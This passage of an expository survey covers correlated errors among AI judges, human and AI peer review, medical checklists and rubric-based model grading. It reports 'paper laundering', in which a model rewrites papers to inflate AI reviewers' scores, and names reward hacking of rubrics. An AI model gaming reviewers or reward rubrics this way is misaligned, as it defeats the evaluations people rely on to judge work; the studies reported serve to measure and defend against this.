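Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much a majority vote improves on the average program in a group, as a share of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. They collected programs from twelve models for 224 contest problems and discarded the programs that failed three basic tests. Groups of three achieved 43% of the expected improvement and groups of five 44%. When all the programs in a group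 came from one model, the figures fell to 27% and 24%.

Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when one prompt asked for unconventional solutions. Correlation was higher on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, where a backup would be most useful. No combination of models beat the best single model. Most of these models are well behind the leaders of late 2026, so the exact percentages may be out of date, but Ron and colleagues used newer models and still found strong correlation.

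### Condorcet's theorem and the nine judges

People who use several model judges instead of one hope that the judges will correct each other's mistakes. The mathematical basis for this hope is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each voter is more likely than not to pick the right one. If the voters err independently, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the panel grows. Three such voters who are each right 70% of the time give a correct majority 78% of the time, and nine do so 90% of the time. If all nine err on the same questions, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one voter.

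Real panels fall between these extremes, and a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish estimates where. It gives the effective number of votes, which is how many independent evaluators would carry as much information as a panel of k correlated ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean correlation)

The correlation between two judges' errors is 0 if they err together only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. A panel of k judges has k effective votes when their errors are uncorrelated, and only one when they are perfectly correlated.

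Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. In the main task, the models judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Five models with the same correlation would have 1.95, and adding more could never raise the total above about 2.6.

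Kish's formula describes how much an average of the votes would vary, so it can't be used to predict how often the majority will be right. To estimate that, Kohli simulated judges who made the same kinds of mistakes as the real ones, at the same rates, but independently. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real panel and 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine real judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. If they had been independent, their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong only about once in 5,000 items.

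Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. All nine judges missed the official answer on 51 items, and on 22 of those, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen it. But ambiguity cannot explain the whole result. The panel also had to choose the better of two responses in a task where the right choice was fixed in advance, and it still had only 1.99 effective votes and fell 6.8 points short.

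Kohli also reports that human annotators have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the models. This figure deserves much less weight, because Kohli drew ten labels per item from the pooled answers and treated the annotators as interchangeable, so it cannot show whether particular people tend to err together. The same annotators had also decided which answers were correct. If most of them shared a misconception, it was counted as correct, and the models that avoided it were marked wrong. People may well be more independent than models, but this comparison does not establish it.

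### Better models and shared errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice results, covering 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, covering 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

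Random choice is a weak baseline, because people and models both pick some wrong answers more often than others. An incorrect answer key would also make good models appear to share an error. Shared errors still have serious practical consequences. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, weaker models got inflated scores, because the judge marked their errors as correct wherever it had made the same ones. The inflation was often largest for models from the judge's own company.

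Higher correlation does not have to mean more shared mistakes, however. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which two evaluators accept false claims, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The rate at which both accept the same false claim is then

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If each evaluator accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.3, both accept the same false claim 8.8% of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.2 reduces this to 7.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.3 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.1%. Stronger models can therefore let fewer errors through together even as their remaining errors become more alike.

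Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in practice with 15 openly available models. They used two kinds of simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint false acceptances fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, joint false acceptances rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. For someone choosing a second model to check the first, its accuracy probably matters more than who made it.

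Gorbett and colleagues also show how to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give two models a pair of claims of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, both must have accepted the false one. On three of the datasets, this method gave lower bounds of 2% to 11% for the share of jointly accepted claims that were false, while the true share was 8% to 37%. The test misses every case in which both models consistently choose the wrong claim, so a low result doesn't show that the models share few errors.

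### What adds independence, and what does not

Once a panel has a few models, neither adding more nor counting their votes more cleverly helps much. Kohli tried one method that infers each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes and another that gives more weight to judges with a better record. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and one whose judges make independent errors. A third method, meant to offset correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another. Rewording the prompt changed almost nothing, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The same limit presumably applies when several models review one scientific paper, or when two copies of a model debate each other.

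A different kind of checker can catch more of the remaining errors than a second checker like the first, even if it is less accurate. In the opening example, 60 wrong answers got past the first checker, and 52 of those also got past a second one with the same misconception. A test that catches only half of the errors, regardless of the misconception behind them, would leave 30.

One way to keep checkers from making the same mistakes is to give each its own evidence. Nuclear plants commonly use several safety channels of different design, and Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky note in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* that each channel takes in plant data separately and can shut the reactor down by itself. If all the channels relied on one faulty reading, their different designs would offer little protection. Similarly, five models that read the same incomplete summary of a patient's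 record will probably all miss what it leaves out, while one that reads the record itself might notice.

Tools such as proof checkers and test suites help for a similar reason, but someone has to write the tests. Knight and Leveson's reply cites a study of eight programs in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. Their explanation was that people who write tests tend to overlook the same things as people who write programs. A model that writes both the code and its tests could easily have the same problem. Tests based on recorded real cases, or written by someone who has not seen the code, should be safer.

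People are probably useful on a panel of models because they learn differently from models, though Kohli leaves open whether mixed panels would do better. But people share blind spots too, as the 27 students did. The nurses' primed checks also suggest that a person adds less if they read the model's answer first.

A panel of models largely fails the first of the four conditions of transfer, that evaluators make different errors. It meets the second only in part, because using several companies' models may dilute one model's preference for its own work but not a bias they all learned. The third, open evidence, is easier to meet, because anyone with a few hundred items whose answers are known can measure how correlated a panel's errors are. Kohli's estimates stabilized after 200 to 300 items.

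When two checkers disagree, a system can switch to a safe fallback without deciding which one is right. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much for too long. Sweden's railways turned the signals red when their two programs disagreed. Disagreement between language models can likewise be used to choose which outputs a person reviews. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, it exposed about 40% of the more accurate model's false acceptances. But a second model's agreement is weak evidence that the first was right.

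## Expert review before acceptance

Journals had to deal with experts' blind spots long before anyone used panels of AI models. To address this, an editor picks a few referees with different knowledge and weighs their reasons instead of counting their votes. Each step guards against a particular failure, and researchers have measured how well some of the steps work.

### From submission to decision

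An editor reads new manuscripts first and rejects those that are out of scope or plainly too weak, which saves referees' time. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), some leading mathematics journals also separate a quick judgement of a paper's importance from the slower check of its correctness.

The editor then chooses the referees. Independent referees guard against favouritism, and a mix of specialists guards against gaps in expertise. The mix seems to matter. In the randomised trial *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, adding a methods expert to the panel improved the final papers, while suggesting reporting guidelines to referees had no significant effect. But editors have little basis for judging individual referees. *Peer Review*, a general account of the practice, cites a study in which no type of training or experience predicted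 who would review well.

Most biomedical journals hide the referees' names from the authors, so that a junior referee can criticise a powerful colleague without fear of revenge. Some also hide the authors' names from the referees, so that a weak paper is not accepted because its author is famous. *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990) tested this second kind of blinding on 127 manuscripts, each of which went to one referee who saw the authors' names and one who did not. The blinded reviews scored slightly higher, 3.5 against 3.1 out of 5, although the blinding failed for about a quarter of the referees. Two larger trials, described in *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review*, found no such improvement. Blinding may still make decisions fairer.

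Each referee writes a report that gives reasons, so the editor can discount a complaint that rests on a misreading and the author knows what to fix. Referees make mistakes, and the author's reply guards against false rejections. The editor then weighs the arguments and accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for revisions. One referee who has found a fatal flaw can therefore outweigh two who liked the paper. "Minor revisions" usually means that the editor can check the changes alone, and "major revisions" that the paper has to go back to the referees.

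### How many errors referees catch

The most direct way to measure how well referees catch errors is to plant some in a paper and count how many they report. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's referees. The 221 who replied each commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking referees to sign their reports measurably changed this number.

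Sara Schroter and colleagues ran a larger test in 2008, putting nine major errors and five minor ones into each of three papers about randomised trials. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 *BMJ* referees examined each paper and found, on average, between 2.6 and about 3 of the nine major errors. Training does not seem to solve the problem. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials of workshops, mentoring and feedback, with 616 referees, and found no effect on the quality of their reports, though the results varied considerably between trials.

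These averages may understate what referees noticed, because a referee who has found one reason to reject a paper has little cause to list its other faults. A journal also uses more than one referee. If three referees each find a random 30% of the errors, independently of one another, together they find 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If all three find the same easy errors, together they still find only 30%. Real panels presumably fall in between, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

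Referees are even worse at detecting fraud, because they usually trust the data. *Science* published two fraudulent stem cell papers by Hwang Woo-Suk after peer review.

### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice measured how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 10% of submissions to two independent committees. The 2021 chairs ran a variant of the experiment after submissions had grown more than fivefold. They describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). The two committees reached different decisions on 25.9% of the papers in 2014 and 23.0% in 2021, according to *The Review Lottery* (2026).

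Most of the committees' agreement on three papers out of four comes from papers that both rejected. If each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree about 24, each accepts 12 that the other rejects, so about half of the papers that get in would have failed with the other committee. Two committees choosing at random would disagree about 37 or 38 papers, so careful review removes only about a third of the disagreement expected by chance.

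A selective conference has to reject many sound papers because others seem more interesting, and experts can reasonably disagree about which those are, so this result does not mean that referees get half of their facts wrong. Beygelzimer and colleagues estimate that making the conference more selective would make its decisions more arbitrary, but that accepting more papers would not make them much more arbitrary. The evidence from planted errors is more worrying for a reader who wants to know whether a published result is correct.

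### Planted errors and AI referees

Models did poorly in early tests of finding errors in papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 published papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one, so an editor would have had to check about 16 reported errors to reach one known error. The models also rarely found the same errors when the researchers ran them again. Given four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the mistakes in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images.

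Those figures are now out of date. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a changed sign on a minor term to percentages that add up to more than 100. Twelve AI reviewers read the papers, and most had false-positive rates below 10% on unaltered copies.

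The choice of model mattered most. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Claude's rate to 53.3% and Gemini's to 37.3% but hardly helped GPT-5.5. Two small models tuned for reviewing machine-learning papers found less than 3% of the errors, even in papers from that field.

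Tools helped where they supplied something the model lacked. Zubeldia and colleagues built a reviewer called Skepthical, which fetches the cited papers, checks algebra with mathematical software and runs code to check numbers. It found 70.6% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, the highest share of any system. Its biggest lead was on false statements about other papers. It found 46.7% of these, and no other system found more than 26.7%. That lead disappeared on the machine-learning papers, where the models seem to have more knowledge of the literature. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found the largest share of all errors in those papers, 81.1%.

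These figures are not directly comparable with the 30% or so of errors that the *BMJ*'s referees found. No human referees read these 30 papers, and some of the planted errors, such as a number that differs in the second decimal place between the abstract and the body, are easy for a program to find but tedious for a person. Models also planted the errors, and a panel of three models judged whether each review had found them. The panel was unanimous 93.5% of the time, but agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy when judges tend to make the same mistakes. The researchers compared the process with a human annotator's work on only one paper.

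### The AAAI-26 pilot

AAAI, a large AI conference, included AI reviews in its live peer review process for 2026. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. The AI reviews gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers. Generating them took less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

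The system went through each paper in five stages, with separate prompts for the story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run Python code in the evaluations and correctness stages, and search the web in the significance stage. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Another automated check flagged possible problems for a person to inspect, such as a review that revealed who the authors were.

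To test the design, Biswas and colleagues made 783 altered copies of papers from the previous year's conference, each with one planted weakness. A single prompt caught 43% of the weaknesses, and the full system caught 64%. The system lost some findings when it combined the notes from its stages. The stage devoted to significance caught 53% of the weaknesses in significance, but the finished reviews included only 45%.

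In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated statements about individual reviews from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews scored better than human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the largest leads in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points that the respondent had not considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54). They scored worse on the other three, as respondents agreed more strongly that AI reviews dwelt on minor issues (by 0.38 points), contained technical errors (0.22) and made wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). The most common complaint in written comments was that AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly.

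The averages may be biased because people chose whether to respond and knew which reviews came from AI. Authors also supplied about 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, so the overall comparison is partly between different groups of people. Committee members preferred AI reviews less strongly than authors did.

Committee members' answers suggest that AI and human reviews catch different things, which is a good reason to use both. Of those who answered, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found a problem a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught.

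### Are AI reviews better, or only more alike?

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, October 2026) made a stronger claim. The study used 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review drafts before journal submission. The 134 human reviews were unusually good. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high in quality.

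Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the human reviewers' guidelines and no tools, and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, then compared the AI and human reviews. The AI reviews did much better on every criterion, cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

Using an AI judge from another company does not rule out bias, since models from different companies may all rate AI-style writing more highly. King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. They also had former editors of major journals judge a sample of pairs without knowing which review was which. The editors also preferred the AI reviews, which is the study's most persuasive result. The study did not measure whether authors' revisions improved the papers, or what would happen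 if journals switched entirely to AI reviewing.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that AI reviews are too similar to each other and too easy to manipulate. To measure similarity, they turned each review into a list of numbers representing its content and wording, then compared the lists on a scale where 1 means identical. Human reviews of the same paper scored 0.811 on average, and AI reviews of the same paper scored 0.882. The difference was larger between reviews of different papers, at 0.470 for people and 0.646 for GPT-5.1, partly because the model kept asking the same stock questions. It was much smaller among real reviews at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, where fully AI-generated reviews scored 0.486 and the rest scored 0.467.

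Baumann and colleagues then had a model rewrite 60 papers, giving it each paper and an earlier AI review but no new experiments or results. The rewriting cost about $0.25 per paper and raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Most of the changes were to style, such as more hedging and more emphatic adjectives, and the more substantial changes were mostly interpretations that the data did not support. The researchers call this paper laundering. Their main experiment shows that AI scores are easy to inflate, but it did not test the rewritten papers on human referees, who may also be susceptible to polish, so we can't conclude from it that human scores are harder to inflate.

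Human scores also predicted ICLR's decisions better than AI scores did. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time. This is only weak evidence that the human scores are more accurate, because the people making the decisions could see the human scores.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they measured different things. King and Worthington compared individual reviews, while Baumann and colleagues studied the effects of many reviews coming from a few models when authors know it. Suppose one AI review finds 60% of a paper's problems, and two more from the same model raise the total only to 65%. Three human referees who each find 30%, with only chance overlap, would together find 66%. The AI review would beat each human review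 in a direct comparison, but the human panel would find slightly more because it has more effective votes. Real referees overlap more than that, so they would find less together than in this example, but it shows how the two studies could both be right.

The findings differ mainly on the quality of AI reviewers' judgement. People at AAAI-26 complained that AI reviews did not separate important problems from minor ones, whereas the editors in the Harvard study preferred AI reviews overall. Some of this difference may be due to newer models, and some to the task, because rapidPeer asks reviewers to help the author, not to decide whether a journal should publish. King and Worthington cite two other comparisons from 2026 with opposite results. In one, with 119 articles from *BMJ Open*, human reports contained more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. In the other, two editors at a cardiology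 journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts above human ones on five of seven criteria.

Model referees meet the four conditions of transfer unevenly. Their errors probably differ from a human author's, but overlap more with those of a model that helped write the paper, and still more with those of other AI referees. They have no rivals to hold back or friends to promote, but their scores run high (an average of 7.3 for GPT and 6.1 for Claude in Baumann and colleagues' test, against 4.3 for people), and authors can push them higher. Open evidence is easier to arrange, because a review can identify the disputed equation or citation. The people who read a negative finding determine whether it has consequences. At AAAI-26, only 13.8% of the committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

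### Experts as referees of AI proofs

When a model writes the paper and people referee it, the first condition is easier to meet, because the referees do not share the model's training. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, has tested this arrangement with journal-style refereeing. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. The systems returned 39 solutions, and 30 paid experts met at Harvard for two days in June to judge them.

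The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names so that no referee would know which company or team was behind a proof. Two or three referees read each proof. They could ask each other to explain mathematics but had to reach their own verdicts. An editorial board then used their reports to reach a single decision: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as a pass.

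Some referees were unsure how to tell minor revisions from major ones, so the organisers gave them a test. A revision was minor if the referee was confident enough in a mathematician in the field fixing the error that they would accept the correction without reading it. A correct and comprehensible proof had to be rated at least "minor revisions", however badly it was written.

The board judged 5 solutions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The referees often found that a proof gave great detail on routine steps but little on the hardest one, sometimes appealing to "standard arguments". On one problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the result from a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, which it attributed to an earlier paper. All three referees noticed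 this. On another, it misquoted a published result at the decisive point, an error the report describes as hard for a non-expert to isolate.

A pass required less than acceptance by a journal does, because a solution could pass without citing its sources. Several solutions to a problem by the geometer Richard Schwartz closely followed his earlier paper, and two of them reused even its labels without citing it. They passed because the mathematics was right, but Abouzaid and colleagues say a journal would probably have rejected one of them immediately if a person had submitted it. For the third batch, in October 2026, the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

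Specialists sometimes disagree even when they meet in one room. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test for AI graders from the second batch. It left out the weakest system and kept only the proofs on which the referees agreed, which reduced 29 solutions to 16. On some of the other 13, the referees may have disagreed only about whether a proof was flawless or needed small repairs, so that number does not measure disagreement about correctness.

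A proof checker could take over part of this work. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* lists five functions of a mathematical referee and finds that a proof checker performs one fully and another in part. The one it performs fully is checking correctness, which referees are least able to guarantee for long proofs. Somebody still has to judge whether the exposition is adequate, and a proof would still compile if its author failed to credit Schwartz.

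### When proofs cost less than referees

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced its ten solutions for $117, or about $12 each. Thirty experts spent two days grading 39 solutions, which is about a day and a half of expert time per solution. More than half failed, so a large share of that time went on proofs that nobody could use. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called grading AI proofs "kind of a painful, thankless task" in an interview with Howlett (2026), *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

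The gap has since widened. GPT-6 Astra attempted the ten problems of the third batch for $36 and solved seven, according to First Proof (2026), and again about 30 experts had to read the results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the computing cost of each result in OpenAI's October release at very roughly $100 to $1,000. The release covered 372 problems, and at First Proof's pace, refereeing one result for each would take about 570 days of expert time. That is only a little over two working years for one person, but no one person is an expert in all the fields, and the specialists in each have other work.

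The same arithmetic applies outside mathematics. In one of the *BMJ* training trials, untrained referees spent an average of 108.5 minutes on a paper. At that speed, two human reviews for each of AAAI-26's 22,977 papers would take about 83,000 hours, or about 40 working years for one person. The AI reviews cost less than $23,000 in total.

An AI referee could read every paper first and send people only the ones it doesn't reject. Suppose 44 of 100 papers are sound, about the pass rate in First Proof's second batch, and the AI referee rejects three quarters of the bad papers and a tenth of the good ones. People would then have to read 54 papers instead of 100, but about 4 sound papers would be rejected without any person seeing them. The author's reply becomes more important in such a system, because it may be the only way to get those papers reconsidered.

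The saving would probably shrink with time, because an author can run the same model before submitting and keep rewriting until the paper passes. Rewriting that corrects real mistakes would help everyone, but the kind that Baumann and colleagues tested would leave human referees with papers whose faults the model can't detect. A journal could make it harder to tailor papers to the model by changing models without notice, or by checking a random sample of accepted and rejected papers by hand.

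First Proof's third batch tried to reduce the burden on reviewers by discouraging wrong answers, deducting points for them but not for blanks. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, a system gains by submitting only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) observes that this makes the burden of reading an incorrect proof part of the evaluation. One of the five systems, Anthropic's Siege, left some problems unanswered. The system built on Kimi K3, an openly available model, submitted solutions that all contained major errors. Most journals have no comparable penalty, so an author who submits ten careless papers loses nothing if one of them is accepted, and referees still have to review the other nine.

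## Checklists and grading rubrics

Referees decide for themselves what to look for in a paper, and the *BMJ*'s referees missed most of the errors that researchers had planted. A checklist specifies in advance a few things to check every time. Hospitals use checklists mainly to keep staff from forgetting steps they already know. Surgical teams know that many patients need antibiotics shortly before the first incision, for example, but in a busy operating room they sometimes forget to give them. Rubrics play a similar role for language models. A rubric lists separate criteria, and a judge, usually another model, grades an output on each one.

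### How the surgical checklist works

In its surgical checklist manual, WHO (2009) tells hospitals to put one person, often a nurse, in charge of the list. At each of the three pauses, this coordinator asks about a few items aloud, and the team member responsible for each answers aloud. The manual recommends five to nine items per pause, each tied to a specific action, and no more than a minute to go through them. If the anaesthetist answers that nobody has given the antibiotics, the team gives them before the surgeon cuts.

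The coordinator should stop the team from moving on until it has dealt with every item. According to the manual, this may irritate colleagues, so hospitals must choose the coordinator carefully. Other people can also hold up the operation. Before the incision, everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurse must each agree on the patient, the procedure and the site. They also answer open questions, such as what worries them about this patient.

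The surgical checklist leaves out most of what a good operation requires. According to a reader's notes on *The Checklist Manifesto*, by the surgeon Atul Gawande, his team even dropped checks on fire prevention to keep it short. The notes also describe two kinds of checklist. With a read-do list, people read each step and then carry it out, which suits emergencies and procedures where order matters. With a do-confirm list, they work from memory and then stop to check that they have missed nothing. The surgical checklist is mostly do-confirm.

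### Infections in Michigan

The best-known success of checklists came from intensive care. Doctors often put a catheter, a thin tube, into a large vein near a patient's heart, and bacteria can travel along it into the blood. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes a study that promoted five precautions in 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan. Staff were to wash their hands, use full sterile barriers, clean the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoid the vein in the groin, and remove catheters that patients no longer needed. A checklist covered these precautions, and staff stopped colleagues who did not follow them, except in emergencies.

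The median infection rate across units fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months, and the mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. Pronovost and colleagues estimated a reduction of up to 66% after adjusting for hospital size and teaching status.

The checklist was only one part of the programme, which also gave the units carts stocked with the right supplies, regular feedback on their infection rates, and safety training. At the start, only 19% of the hospitals included chlorhexidine in their catheter kits. Six weeks after the researchers wrote to the chief executives, 64% stocked it in the carts. Pronovost and colleagues did not test the parts separately, and they had no control group because every unit wanted to join and to choose when. Nearly half of the units supplied no data from before the programme.

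England then copied the programme in more than 200 units and ended with 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, about the same as Michigan. But the units joined in stages, and Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, point out that those still waiting to join improved just as quickly. Of the 17 participating units the researchers visited, one transformed its practices, five strengthened what they were already doing, and 11 changed little. The precautions had been government policy since 2007, and some staff resented the programme as one more order from above.

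Dixon-Woods and colleagues think the original Michigan effect was probably real, and they cite a later randomised trial in which hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend. Still, the evidence above suggests that a list adds little where staff already know what is on it and nothing else changes.

### Eight hospitals and Ontario

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the WHO checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications, including death, fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

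Five years later, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) found almost no change in deaths or complications. Ontario had required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. The study compared 109,341 procedures from the three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted one with 106,370 from the three months after. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. The results are consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, which leaves room for a modest benefit but rules out a halving.

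One explanation is that Ontario's staff did not really use the list. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but Lucian Leape of Harvard doubts such figures in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Observations elsewhere give reasons for doubt. *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals* describes British hospitals where staff ran through the items aloud but often carried on with other tasks during the pause. In a hospital in a low-income country, a nurse ticked the boxes alone, based on what he thought had happened. *Attitudes and compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist* reports that Chinese teams had completion rates above 97% for three items that the health ministry had kept on its list, but discussed equipment problems in only 66% of cases and the patient's recovery in 28%.

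Urbach and colleagues also cite a Dutch hospital that completed the whole checklist in only 39% of operations. The odds of death fell by 77% for those patients but did not fall for the others. Staff may be more likely to skip items when a patient is in danger, and Urbach and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the difference, which would make the result weaker evidence for completing the checklist.

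Training may also matter. Most of the other studies that found large benefits combined the checklist with extensive team training, which Ontario did not require. But 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some special programme or course, so a complete lack of preparation cannot explain Ontario's result.

Alternatively, the first study may have exaggerated the benefit. It compared the same hospitals before and after, without a control group, so anything else that changed could have contributed. People may also work more carefully when they know that researchers are studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found the same improvement whether or not an observer was in the room, but the staff still knew about the study.

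The results from individual hospitals suggest that the improvement had more than one cause. At one hospital, the share of patients who got antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. This is what one would expect if the checklist worked by reminding people. At another, 94% of patients got all six safety measures that the researchers tracked, both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork, the Hawthorne effect or chance could explain that drop.

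Ontario also had less room for improvement. Most of its procedures were day surgery, and its death rate before the checklist was lower than the eight hospitals' rate after they adopted it. In the four hospitals in rich countries that Haynes and colleagues studied, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could easily be chance.

González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, reviewed three meta-analyses, which all linked the WHO checklist to fewer deaths and complications. Most of the underlying studies were observational. González Mariño also graded the meta-analyses with a standard quality tool and rated overall confidence in their results "critically low". The checklist probably helps where it gets people to do something they had been neglecting. There is poor evidence that a government can halve surgical deaths by making hospitals report their use of the checklist.

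### From a request to a score

Developers turned to rubrics because a model judge that gives one overall mark has to decide for itself what matters. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a method that generates a separate list for each request:

1. Several small models answer the request, some well and some badly. A larger model looks at the answers and writes down the ways in which an answer could fail, as yes-or-no questions. It gives each question a weight from 0 to 100.
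2. A model judge scores a new answer on each question from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the method takes the average. For questions that code can settle exactly, such as whether a text contains three commas, a program also checks the answer, and its result counts for half of the score.
3. The method combines the scores into a weighted average.
4. The model in training produces two answers to each request. Training then makes the higher-scoring answer more likely and the lower-scoring one less likely, using only the 40% of pairs that differ most on some question.

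The researchers created checklists for 130,000 requests and used them to train a small Qwen model. The model improved on all five benchmarks they tried. On InFoBench, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, its score rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. Training on scores from reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences, gave mixed results. However, training with one reward model worked much better than training with the checklists on a benchmark of general conversation.

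People can also write the criteria. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians in 60 countries helped develop the test, which contains 5,000 conversations. The leading models had doubled their average scores within a year, but their performance dropped by a third in the worst case, and they were still unreliable in emergencies and in seeking the context they needed. An average over many criteria and conversations can hide such failures.

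Many rubrics use strict yes-or-no verdicts and include faults as well as merits. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula:

score = (weights of merits present + weights of faults absent) / (sum of all weights)

Suppose a rubric lists two merits, with weights 5 and 3, and one fault, with weight 2. An answer that has the first merit, lacks the second and avoids the fault scores (5 + 2) / 10, or 70%. A blank answer would score 20% for avoiding the fault.

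### Higher scores and worse answers

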